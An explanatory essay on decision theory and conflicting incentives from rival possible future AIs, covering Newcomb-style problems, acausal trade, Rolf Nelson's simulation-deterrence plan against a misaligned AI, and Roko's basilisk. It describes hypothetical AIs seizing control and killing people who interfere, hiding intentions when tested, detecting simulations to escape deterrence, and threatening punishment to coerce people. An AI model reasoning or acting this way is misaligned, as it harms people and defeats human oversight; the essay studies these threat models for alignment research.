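# Conflicting incentives from rival possible future AIs

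## The decision problem and the ideas it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. One problem in the field concerns people who live before very powerful AI arrives. Their choices may affect which of several possible AI systems gains power. These systems would pursue incompatible goals, and each might reward or punish people for what they did before it existed. People would then face conflicting incentives, because one possible AI may punish conduct that another would reward.

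Suppose an engineer has job offers from two laboratories. The first hopes to build an AI called A₁ and the second an AI called A₂. The two AIs would have incompatible goals, and only one will end up in control. That AI could use old records to find out who had worked for which laboratory. The engineer prefers the world that A₁ would make, but suspects that A₂, if it won, would penalise everyone who had helped A₁. The decision problem is how much that suspicion should affect the engineer's choice.

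### The general form

Call the AI systems that might come to power the possible successors, A₁ to Aₙ, and call each way history could go a branch. An act *a* gives Aᵢ a probability pᵢ(a) of coming to power, and if Aᵢ does so the actor receives a payoff uᵢ(a). That payoff covers everything the actor cares about in the branch, from how the AI runs the world to any personal reward or penalty. The expected utility of the act is the value of each outcome times its probability, summed:

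EU(a) = p₁(a) · u₁(a) + p₂(a) · u₂(a) + … + pₙ(a) · uₙ(a)

The act appears twice in every term. The engineer's job changes the odds of the race, whereas an ordinary decision table requires states that are independent of the acts, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. Someone betting on a horse race meets this requirement, and so can attach a fixed probability to each horse and then compare bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the mistake of ignoring the requirement with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing.

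An example with invented numbers illustrates the two channels. Suppose the engineer values a world run by A₁ at 100 and a world run by A₂ at 40. Suppose also that A₁ has a 51% chance of winning if the engineer joins the first laboratory and a 49% chance otherwise.

| | Join the first laboratory | Join the second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| No rewards or penalties | 70.6 | 69.4 |
| A₂ takes 30 from those who helped A₁ | 55.9 | 69.4 |
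| A₁ also takes 30 from those who helped A₂ | 55.9 | 54.7 |

For any two acts *a* and *b*, the gap splits exactly into two sums:

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ [pᵢ(a) − pᵢ(b)] · uᵢ(b) + Σ pᵢ(a) · [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)]

The first sum is the act's effect on which AI exists, and the second is its effect on how that AI treats the actor. In the middle row of the table, the first sum is 1.2 in favour of A₁'s laboratory and the second is 14.7 against it. One person can hardly change the odds but would bear all of a personal penalty, so even a moderate penalty can outweigh a real preference about the future. In the bottom row, the two penalties nearly offset each other, so the original preference decides again. This is the idea behind the symmetry argument, which claims that the demands of opposed possible beings cancel.

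### Paying for the past

So far the engineer has assumed that A₂ would carry out the penalty, but it is hard to see why it would. By the time A₂ holds power, the engineer has already chosen, and punishment cannot change that choice. Punishing would also use resources that A₂ could put toward its own goals. Rewards raise the same difficulty, because A₂ would already have received the help.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the general puzzle as a game in three moves. A threatener decides whether to make a threat, the target decides whether to give in, and if the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. Carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off and can no longer change the target's choice, so a threatener who considers only future consequences won't do it. A target who expects this will refuse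 to give in.

Clifton gives several reasons why real threats work. Someone who deals with others repeatedly can build a reputation for carrying out threats. People also punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players typically refuse unfair splits. A threatener can also make a commitment, which means binding themselves in advance to a plan they might later prefer to drop, for instance by removing the option of backing down.

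These remedies work poorly for a future AI. When the engineer chooses, A₂ does not exist, so it has no track record and cannot bind itself (though its builders might bind it, and once in power it might want a reputation with somebody else). The remaining possibility is that A₂'s reasoning would lead it to act as though it had made the commitment, and that people today could foresee this. The main decision theories differ on whether rational agents reason this way.

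### Three theories of choice

Under all of these decision theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ in how they interpret "if" in "the probability of this outcome if I do that".

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges acts only by their effects and recommends the act whose effects are best. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability and recommends the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Followers of the logical decision theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) choose as if they were settling the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that the choice between these theories matters more for AI systems than for people, since other agents can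 copy or inspect an AI's code.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

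A follower of CDT reasons that the million is already either there or not. Let *q* be the probability that it is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 dollars whatever *q* is. A follower of EDT treats each choice as evidence about whether the million is there. If the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is 990,000 dollars. If the agent takes both, the expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or 11,000 dollars. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Functional decision theory gives the same two figures for a different reason, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work out in *Functional Decision Theory*. The predictor's model of the agent runs the agent's own reasoning, so an agent who imagines that reasoning reaching a different decision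 must also imagine a different prediction.

Defenders of CDT grant that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they answer that the problem is odd because it rewards irrationality, and that it can be sensible to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though the act is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what agents choose, not to how they reach the choice, so anyone can collect the million by predictably leaving the thousand behind. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% favouring two boxes and 31.2% favouring one.

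The same problem arises without an unusually accurate predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed, with some probability *p* of cooperation. Cooperating then yields 2*p* and defecting yields 2*p* + 1, so CDT defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. EDT and the logical theories compare only the outcomes in which both programs make the same choice, 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so they cooperate.

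The two players' choices don't have to match every time. If they match 90% of the time, the expected payoff is 1.8 given cooperation and 1.2 given defection. With these payoffs, cooperation has the higher conditional expected payoff as long as the choices match more than 75% of the time. This matters for the engineer's case because nobody should expect perfect prediction there.

EDT and the logical theories agree in both of these problems but disagree in two others. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT in its usual form recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence that the agent has the lesion, while CDT and functional decision theory recommend smoking. Some versions of EDT do not recommend abstaining. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent dying in the desert meets a driver who will give her a lift in return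 for 1,000 dollars on arrival, and who detects lies with 99% accuracy.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | keep the money | keep the money | pay |

The hitchhiker's problem is the closest to the puzzle about A₂. Once she is safe in the city, paying neither benefits her nor gives her evidence of anything good, so both CDT and EDT advise against it. The driver predicts this and leaves her behind. Yudkowsky and Soares treat her death as equivalent to losing a million dollars. If the driver is equally likely to misjudge agents who would pay and agents who would not, the first kind expects to lose 10,990 dollars and the second 990,000. Followers of functional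 decision theory therefore pay, as they would have wanted to commit themselves to do. Paying is an example of follow-through, which means carrying out a promise or threat after the other side has acted.

An AI that reasoned this way might reward or punish past conduct without ever having made a commitment. But the policy benefits the AI only if people foresee it and change their behaviour because of it. If they would ignore the prospect, punishing them would only waste resources. Functional decision theory also has a central gap, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede, because nobody has a satisfactory general method for working out what else would differ if a fixed procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

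### Acausal influence, threats and trades

Acausal influence or exchange occurs between agents who cannot affect each other physically but can predict each other. In *Can You Control the Past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines two deterministic software twins in distant rooms with exactly the same inputs, so whatever one writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's. Carlsmith describes this as a kind of control over events with which one has no causal contact, including past events. Some readers objected that "control" is a misleading word for correlation.

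The engineer's choice affects A₂'s later behaviour causally, through records and memories, so even an engineer who followed CDT would take the penalty into account if certain of it. A₂'s policy can influence the engineer's choice only through the engineer's prediction of A₂. That influence may extend to whether A₂ exists. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, noted that an agent's policy can determine which instances of it exist, and gave the example of a grandfather who has children only if his grandchildren would take one box.

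A deal made this way is called acausal trade. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, without communicating and perhaps without evidence that the other exists. One of them may exist in the other's future. Either side could try to back out at the last moment, but the entry argues that a good enough predictor would have foreseen that too. This argument depends on accurate prediction, and a person guessing at the policy of an AI that nobody has built yet is far from 99% accurate.

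A trade, acausal or not, is a conditional exchange that leaves both sides better off than if they had no dealings. A threat is a conditional plan to harm someone, made only to change what the victim does, where carrying out the plan would also hurt the threatener. In the table below, the threat figures come from Clifton, and the trade figures are made up to match. Helping lowers the actor's payoff by 2 and raises the AI's by 5, while the reward lowers the AI's payoff by 2 and raises the actor's by 5.

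| What happens | Threat (target, threatener) | Trade (actor, AI) |
|---|---|---|
| No dealings | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The other side complies | −5, +5 | +3, +3 |
| The other side refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

The target of a threat does worse than zero in both of the lower rows, so it would prefer that the threat had never been made. No one in the trade column is left worse off by the offer. The threatener is tempted not to follow through after a refusal, when dropping the threat would save it 2, whereas the trading AI is tempted after it has received the help, when withholding the reward would leave it with 5 instead of 3.

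Without the top row, the difference is hard to see. Once a threat has been made, moving from refusal to compliance benefits both parties, and the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with, and philosophers have long argued about how to choose that baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* recounts Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. A future AI that treats its helpers well and everyone else badly raises a similar question. On the definitions used here, the answer depends on how it would have treated people if it had no hope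 of influencing them.

Decision theorists and alignment writers have studied the problem through a series of cases, starting with Rolf Nelson's 2007 plan for one possible AI to deter another and Roko's basilisk, in which a single future AI threatens people alive today. When several possible AIs make opposite demands, the older debate about whether rival demands cancel, familiar from Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging, applies again. Researchers have also studied how possible AIs might bargain with one another or race to make commitments, and have run experiments on how existing language models choose.

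## Rolf Nelson's 2007 plan for one possible AI to deter another

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed putting a misaligned AI under the same kind of pressure as the engineer choosing between two laboratories, who fears what a future AI might do to people. People would promise that, if an aligned AI came to power, they would have it simulate the misaligned AI that might have come to power instead. The simulated copy would see exactly what the original would have seen, and its fate would depend on how it treated the simulated humans. A misaligned AI that had really taken over would know about the promise but could not tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it might spare humanity to be safe.

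Nelson first posted the plan to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. His example was a misaligned AI whose only goal was to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places, and which was about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. If the copy tried this, Nelson would shut it down before it finished the calculation, but if it relented, he would let it finish. He asked readers to assume that nothing they did could make the aligned AI more likely to win, so the plan could work only through the misaligned AI's expectations.

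### The coin puzzle

Later that year Nelson restated the plan as a puzzle, on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Alice and Bob each offer to build an aligned AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would build a misaligned AI by mistake, but nobody can find out which of them is competent until it is too late. Choosing the builder by coin toss gives humanity a 50% chance of getting an aligned AI, and the puzzle is how to do better.

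The AI that Bob would build is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that only maximises the reward it receives. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nelson used a version with limits on computing time and program length. He assumed it could predict people better than they predict each other and would outwit them as soon as they read its output.

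If nobody has promised anything and Bob wins the toss, his AI tricks people into building robots that hold down its reward button forever, then jails or kills anyone who might interfere. Nelson sets the value of this outcome to the AI at 1. The AI could instead take control, build its robots and otherwise leave people free to live as they like, which Nelson values at 0.999. The AI chooses the first outcome because it is worth 0.001 more, even though humanity loses everything.

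Before the toss, Alice announces what her AI will do if she wins. It will build Bob's AI inside a simulation and feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won. If the simulated AI leaves people free, it will keep receiving reward. Otherwise Alice's AI will shut it down, an outcome worth 0. The announcement has to be prominent and credible, because Bob's AI must learn of it and believe it.

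Bob's AI now comes into existence whichever way the coin lands. It sees the same things either way, so it makes the same choice. Let *s* be its credence that it is in Alice's simulation.

| | Payoff if real | Payoff if simulated | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize everything | 1 | 0 | 1 − *s* |
| Spare people | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Sparing people is better whenever *s* exceeds 0.001. If the AI thinks the two possibilities equally likely, seizing everything is worth only 0.5. Humanity's chance of a tolerable outcome rises from 50% to nearly 100%, even though Bob's AI cares no more about people than before.

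More generally, suppose that sparing people costs the AI *c* in reality and gains it *r* in the simulation. It should spare them if

*s* · *r* > (1 − *s*) · *c*

Most objections to the plan amount to saying that *s* or *r* is too small, or that *c* is too large.

Nelson called the plan deterrence, but by the definitions used here it is closer to a trade. If Alice had announced nothing, Bob's AI would never have existed in the branch where she wins, so shutting it down there leaves it no worse off than if the two sides had never dealt with each other. Before the toss, the announcement raises the expected reward of Bob's AI from 0.5 to 0.999. Alice's side runs a simulation, and in return Bob's AI spares people in the branch where Alice's side loses.

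The plan also places weaker requirements on the misaligned AI's decision theory than Newcomb's problem or Parfit's hitchhiker would. Even an AI that follows CDT could accept the argument, since an AI in the simulation would suffer the effects of its own act. Alice is the one who has trouble following through, because once she has won, running the simulation uses up resources and has no effect on the branch where she lost. She solves this by building the behaviour into her AI.

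### Program length and the chance of being in a simulation

The coin is fair, so a person might simply set *s* at 50%. AIXI measures probability by program length instead. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular program of *L* bits would be 2^(−*L*), and every extra bit would halve it. The odds between two explanations therefore depend only on the difference in their lengths:

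log₂ P(simulated) − log₂ P(real) = L(real) − L(simulated)

The two explanations that Bob's AI must compare contain the same laws of physics and the same history up to the toss, and recording heads takes as much space as recording tails. They differ in their instructions for finding the AI's own inputs and outputs within the world. Nelson suggests that one program might look for the first powerful AI and the other for the second.

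A credence of 0.001 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999, which is a penalty of 9.96 bits. The plan therefore works on Bob's AI if the simulated explanation is less than about 10 bits longer than the real one. Replacing "first" with "second" seems to add fewer bits than that, but Nelson offered this as an illustration and did not prove that the real programs would be so close in length.

Alice's AI must also be transparent, meaning that Bob's AI must be able to work out what it will do. Nelson's version of AIXI assigns zero reward for ever to any scenario it cannot compute. If it could not compute Alice's AI, it would expect zero reward in the simulation whether or not it spared people. The gain *r* would then be zero, so its choice would depend only on the real branch, where seizing everything is better. Nelson noted that this result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If rewards ran from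 −1 to 0, the same AI would regard an incomputable scenario as the best possible one and seek it out.

In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson later observed that this kind of AI cannot act constructively once it knows of computers at least as powerful as itself. Most futures with an aligned AI in charge would contain such computers. The plan may therefore be unable to influence the agent he had chosen for the coin puzzle.

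### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Nelson learned in December 2007 that a philosopher had already described a similar case, with people in place of AIs. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, so the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

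Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he ought to be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. Elga argues for this even split with another case, in which researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%, and it should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the toss affects neither the duplication nor who he is.

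Elga's controversial step is to claim that Al's credence in heads should also be 10% if he learns that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails. In support, Elga imagines researchers who wake only one of the two, chosen by the toss. Whoever wakes has learned nothing new about the coin. Together these claims require credences of 5% in each heads possibility and 45% in each tails possibility, so he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

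Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that principles of this type rest on a confusion between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not, and that they lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical situations. Others have objected that Elga's controversial step already assumes the principle it is meant to support.

Nelson's puzzle can survive these criticisms because it does not need the principle. Elga applies the principle only to people who exist in the same possible world. He calls the wider version absurd because it would require everyone to give even odds to being a brain in a vat. Bob's AI and its copy never exist in the same world, since only the original exists if Bob wins and only the copy exists if Alice wins. The AI's credence comes from the lengths of the two programs and a coin toss whose result it has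 not seen.

The principle does matter once either side makes identical copies in bulk. This made Elga uneasy about his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by stocking his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him and facing torture if they surrendered. The defenders could have responded with thousands of their own, and he with millions. Elga did not like to think that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

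Nelson had described the same escape for Bob's AI in an early draft. After winning, the AI could run *M* copies of itself, show them the evidence it had seen, and give them full reward. If it then considered itself equally likely to be the original, any one of these copies, or the copy in Alice's simulation, its credence that it was in Alice's simulation would be 1 in *M* + 2. About a thousand copies would bring that below 0.001. But the original would lose interest in the copies once it discovered that it was the original. It would foresee this, so it would not start unless it could make the copies self-sufficient, perhaps by hiding them underground or in space. Nelson withdrew the draft when he realised that AIXI does not work this way, but he kept the danger on his list for AIs that follow something like EDT.

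### The discussion on LessWrong in 2010

When the plan came up again in 2010 on the online forum LessWrong, one participant thought that Nelson's original version had not quite made sense but that others had since repaired it. In the repaired version, the aligned AI cooperates with the misaligned one instead of deterring it, presumably along with many other possible AIs that all simulate one another, and none of them gains by moving first. Someone else pointed out that a straightforward trade requires a credible partner and an AI that cares about what happens in branches other than its own, but does not require that AI to be confused about where it is. Later proposals to reward misaligned AIs for sparing humanity, such as the one in Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), develop this idea.

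Another commenter thought that a misaligned AI could defeat the plan by altering itself, before it ever looked at the outside world, so that it could not understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would find the alteration already in place and would have no reason to threaten it. The reply was that this fails against a simulator who will carry out the threat regardless. The argument then turned to when the alteration would pay. Let Pb be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it converts the Earth into hardware, Pg its chance if it leaves the Earth alone, and Pn its credence that it is *not* in a simulation. An altered AI always converts the Earth. That succeeds only outside a simulation, so its overall chance is Pb × Pn. An unaltered AI spares people and has a chance of Pg wherever it is. Altering itself is therefore rational only if

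Pb × Pn > Pg

With the figures from the coin puzzle, Pb is 1 and Pg is 0.999, so the AI must be more than 99.9% sure that it is real before it refuses. This matches the earlier threshold of 0.001. The threshold depends heavily on how much the AI gives up by showing restraint. If Pb were 0.99 and Pg were 0.9, the AI would need a credence of about 9% that it was in a simulation before it spared anyone. If the simulator persists, an AI that makes itself unable to hear the threat does exactly as well as one that hears it and refuses. Whether a simulator would persist against an AI that cannot hear it depends on which of them commits first.

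Another objection was that an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible may not count simulated ones. It would reason that if it is real, it can safely destroy humanity, and if it is in a simulation, nothing it does will affect the number of paperclips. In the condition above, *r* is then zero, so the plan fails to deter the AI however likely it thinks a simulation is. Defenders conceded that the plan works only on AIs with satiable goals, such as completing some finite calculation. For such an AI, a result obtained inside a simulation is as good as any other, because real hardware has to run the calculation.

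One participant said that if threatened this way, they would tell the simulator to go ahead, because only the outcome in the underlying reality matters and their simulated selves would agree. Someone else gave the example of an agent that thinks it 50% likely that it is in a simulation. If it gives in, it would lose 10 in reality and gain 10 in the simulation. If it refuses, it would gain 50 in reality and lose 100 in the simulation. When all outcomes count equally, giving in has an expected utility of 0 and refusing −25. If simulated outcomes count for a thousandth as much, the figures become about −5 and +25, so the agent refuses. A person might well discount simulated outcomes like this, but the AI in Nelson's example has no reason to, because its only goal is the finished calculation.

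Participants also disagreed about whether a simulation could fool a very capable AI. A sceptic thought that the AI might notice small discrepancies, or work out that its universe doesn't allow detailed simulations with any plausible amount of resources. The reply was that an AI raised in a simulation has never seen reality and doesn't know how much detail to expect, and that the simulator could edit the AI's memory whenever it became suspicious. The sceptic doubted that this would be easy with an AI that redesigns its own memory. The dispute matters because the plan also needs the real AI to remain unsure whether it is in a simulation. If the real AI knows of a test that would expose any simulation, it can run the test, conclude that it isn't in one, and do as it likes.

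### Nelson's own doubts

Nelson saw the plan as a possible last line of defence and gave it a small chance of success, though not a negligible one given the stakes. In December 2007 he listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation. It might reject the idea through faulty reasoning, because its builders had given it an axiom that its world is real, or because it had evolved under conditions that favoured ignoring the possibility. Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. It might also have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it by reward or punishment, even when giving way would serve its other goals.

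An AI that cannot conceive of being in a simulation would have no reason to hide its intentions in one, so people could test it there before releasing it, as Nelson had noted in October. The plan and this test therefore suit opposite types of AI, though both or neither might work on some types in between.

By 2012 Nelson was paying much more attention to how the people making the promise might fail to keep it. They might never get an aligned AI. If they did, simulating a misaligned one might be too expensive, create a real risk that it would escape, or break a later society's rules about creating minds. Perhaps nobody would bother. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* he also describes a "credibility gap", in which people's promises today have no effect on what they do later. They might lose the desire to follow through, or keep a vague promise in whatever way was most convenient.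 Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, adds that a misaligned AI might doubt that Nelson in particular would have any say over an aligned AI in 2050.

The worry about vagueness applies especially to the Open Promise, which Nelson had proposed in November 2007. People would promise to ask a future aligned AI which promise would have been the most useful for them to make, and then keep that one. It could use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources, could not require anything blatantly unethical, and had to bring a benefit of at least the same proportion. Lowering the risk of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995% would be enough. People would not have to design a good deterrent in advance, but the misaligned AI would have to guess what they will eventually decide they promised.

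One failure on Nelson's 2012 list can occur even when every party is rational and honest. An AI may value resources in strict proportion to the share of the cosmos it controls, and even a small change to its plans may carry some minimum loss or risk. If that loss exceeds anything people would be willing and able to give the copy, no bargain is possible.

### More than two possible AIs

The coin puzzle contains a single misaligned AI, and Alice knows which one it is. In 2010 a graduate student on LessWrong objected that nobody could promise to simulate every AI that might arise. One might want large Mersenne primes and another the digits of π, and the student could think of at least three constants from their own research that an AI might want. With so many candidates, each AI should think it very unlikely that anyone would simulate it in particular.

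The reply was that the simulator need not cover them all. It could draw AIs at random from roughly the distribution of those that might have been built. The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose that an aligned AI wins with probability *q*, and that otherwise one of *N* equally likely misaligned AIs does. An aligned winner picks *K* of the *N* at random and simulates each of them once. A particular misaligned AI then exists in reality with probability (1 − *q*)/*N* and in a simulation with probability *qK*/*N*. Its odds of being in a simulation are

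*qK* / (1 − *q*)

The number of possible AIs no longer affects the result. Any given AI is unlikely to be simulated, but it is equally unlikely to come to power, and an AI that finds itself existing has to compare those two chances. Random sampling also resolves another participant's worry that a good future might spend all its resources simulating disasters that never happened.

What the reply does need is a sample that resembles the real distribution. If the simulator picks some AI a hundred times too rarely, that AI's odds of being in a simulation shrink by the same factor. With invented numbers:

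| Chance that an aligned AI wins | AIs simulated | Sampling of this AI | Its credence that it is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | accurate | 50% |
| 1% | 1 | accurate | 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 100 times too rare | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 times too rare | 9% |

Only the third case falls below the 0.1% threshold from the coin puzzle. Running more simulations can make up for poor guesses, but it can't deter a type of AI that the simulator never thinks of.

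Nate Soares, whose comments Matolcsi quotes, raised a modern version of this difficulty. In his example, humanity survives in perhaps 1% of branches, while an AI that makes paperclips takes another 1%, an AI that makes giant gold obelisks takes another 1%, and so on. The survivors would struggle to work out what had killed everyone elsewhere, and would have many AIs to deal with. Matolcsi answers that they can simulate whole societies on the verge of building AI and see which AIs emerge, so they don't have to guess the AIs' goals. They would have to guess at histories instead, which seems easier for people who remember their own, but the simulations would have to be far larger.

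Soares's figures also point to a problem unrelated to the variety of goals. If aligned AIs win only 1% of the time and each simulates one misaligned AI, the odds of being in a simulation are 1 to 99. The reward *r* must then be more than 99 times the cost *c*. That condition is easily met for an AI with a modest, finite goal, since sparing people hardly reduces its chance of success. For an AI that always wants more resources, the survivors would have to hand over 99 times what they were asking for.

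A misaligned AI that came to power could also run simulations of its own rivals and reward them for something different from sparing people. Nelson allows for this in his 2012 list, which includes the possibility that other simulation arguments completely overwhelm his. With several simulators, a misaligned AI has to add up what each would give it for sparing people, weighted by the odds that it is in that simulator's simulation, and subtract what others would give it for doing the opposite.

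Two arguments give some reason to expect the total to favour humanity. Matolcsi argues that a civilisation descended from humans would have at least as much reason as a misaligned AI to simulate Earth at this point in its history. Turchin stresses that extermination is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can still change its mind. Turchin's argument is strongest for an AI that is already secure. However, Turchin considers a young AI the most dangerous kind. People might still try to stop such an AI, so waiting could be the greater risk for it.

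One participant in the 2010 discussion applied the same reasoning to people. The participant could not see why people today should not actively help misaligned AIs if those AIs are much more likely to win than aligned ones and try to outweigh whatever an aligned AI offers or threatens.

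## Roko's basilisk: a threat from a single future AI

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did too little to bring it about. Here the AI pressures people, whereas in Nelson's plan people pressure a future AI. A LessWrong member called Roko posted the thought experiment in July 2010. Roko's AI was benevolent, and he was arguing that nobody should build one of that kind. Popular versions often make the AI malevolent and treat the story as a reason to obey it.

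### Roko's argument

In 2010 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to create an aligned AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded both the institute and LessWrong, had proposed that such an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", an idealised version of what people collectively want. Roko, then an intern at the institute, asked how that AI would treat the institute's own supporters, and suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, reproduces the main passage in its article *Roko's basilisk*.

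The reasoning was utilitarian. A benevolent AI could save many of the roughly 150,000 people who die every day, so even a short delay would mean many more deaths. If fear of punishment made donors more generous, the AI might accept the suffering of those who still held back. Roko called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". People who had ignored the problem would be safe, while perhaps the less generous half of those already trying to help would suffer. Roko added that anyone who gave more out of fear would make the AI even more likely to want to punish them.

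The threat works only if five things are true:

1. People will build an AI of this kind.
2. The AI would gain from people's having expected it to punish them.
3. It would follow through once in power, although the donations would by then lie in the past.
4. People today can predict it well enough that their choices and its follow-through depend on each other.
5. Those people would give in.

Roko concluded that the institute should change its plans and design an AI that could not use punishment as an incentive. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm the institute's gates, not increase donations, Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, traces much of the later confusion to a slip in logic. Someone who argues that a certain AI would torture people who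 fail to donate may be giving a reason to donate or a reason not to build the AI, and Roko meant the second.

The post also suggested a cheap way for donors to escape the threat. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. A donor could therefore buy a ticket, commit to giving away any winnings, and count that as keeping their side of the bargain.

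### A later agent that threatens an earlier one

A model with two agents shows how a threat could work backwards in time. The earlier agent is Alice and the later one is Bob (not the two builders in Nelson's puzzle). Bob is a program that will do things Alice likes if she leaves it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that somebody will one day run it. She therefore knows what each choice will lead to, so the threat affects her before Bob exists.

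If Bob followed CDT, Alice could see from the code that Bob would treat her choice as already made and would not use resources to punish it. If Bob follows a logical decision theory instead, Bob can regard punishing as part of the policy that made Alice pay, because Alice has to work through Bob's reasoning to predict Bob, and her prediction therefore already includes whatever Bob later concludes.

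Four months before Roko's post, Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) described a similar model, which Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop at the institute. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and he threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Revealing it would ruin them both. The baron's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
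| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The baron has four possible plans, and he assumes the countess will know which one he has adopted. If he plans to reveal the affair whatever she does, she keeps her money and both get −100. If he plans to keep silent whatever she does, or to reveal it only if she pays, she refuses and both get 0. If he plans to reveal it only if she refuses, she pays, because −10 is better for her than −100. That plan earns him 10, so he adopts it.

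For this to work, the baron must act after the countess, and she must know his plan and treat it as a fact she cannot change. He must also know that she treats it this way. They can't both have this advantage.

A future AI would automatically act after the people it threatened, but the other conditions are much harder to meet. The baron also never has to carry out his threat, so he can threaten something disastrous for himself without suffering the consequences. Roko's AI, however, would have to punish a great many people, because hardly anyone gives away all of their disposable income.

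### Whether people would build it and whether it would gain

Alice is certain that Bob will exist, but nobody can be certain that a particular AI will. The basilisk's existence also depends on the people it threatens. If its builders foresee that a design would torture people, they can choose a different one, as Yudkowsky said he would have done.

The best reply is that a threat can work without certainty. Roko later mentioned probabilities of around 1 in 500, and even a chance that small could outweigh the cost of a donation if the punishment were extreme enough. One frightened donor also can't prevent everyone else from building the AI. An individual might therefore worry, but the builders could still pick a safer design, as Roko wanted them to.

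The commenter's remark about the mob is a stronger objection than Roko's answer suggests. If the prospect of punishment turns people against the project, it makes the AI less likely to exist, and the AI has no reason to adopt the policy. A defender could answer that the threat applies only to a small group already committed to the cause, who may be more inclined to comply than to revolt. Whether the AI gains then depends on how many of them the threat would persuade and how many it would drive away, and nobody has measured either.

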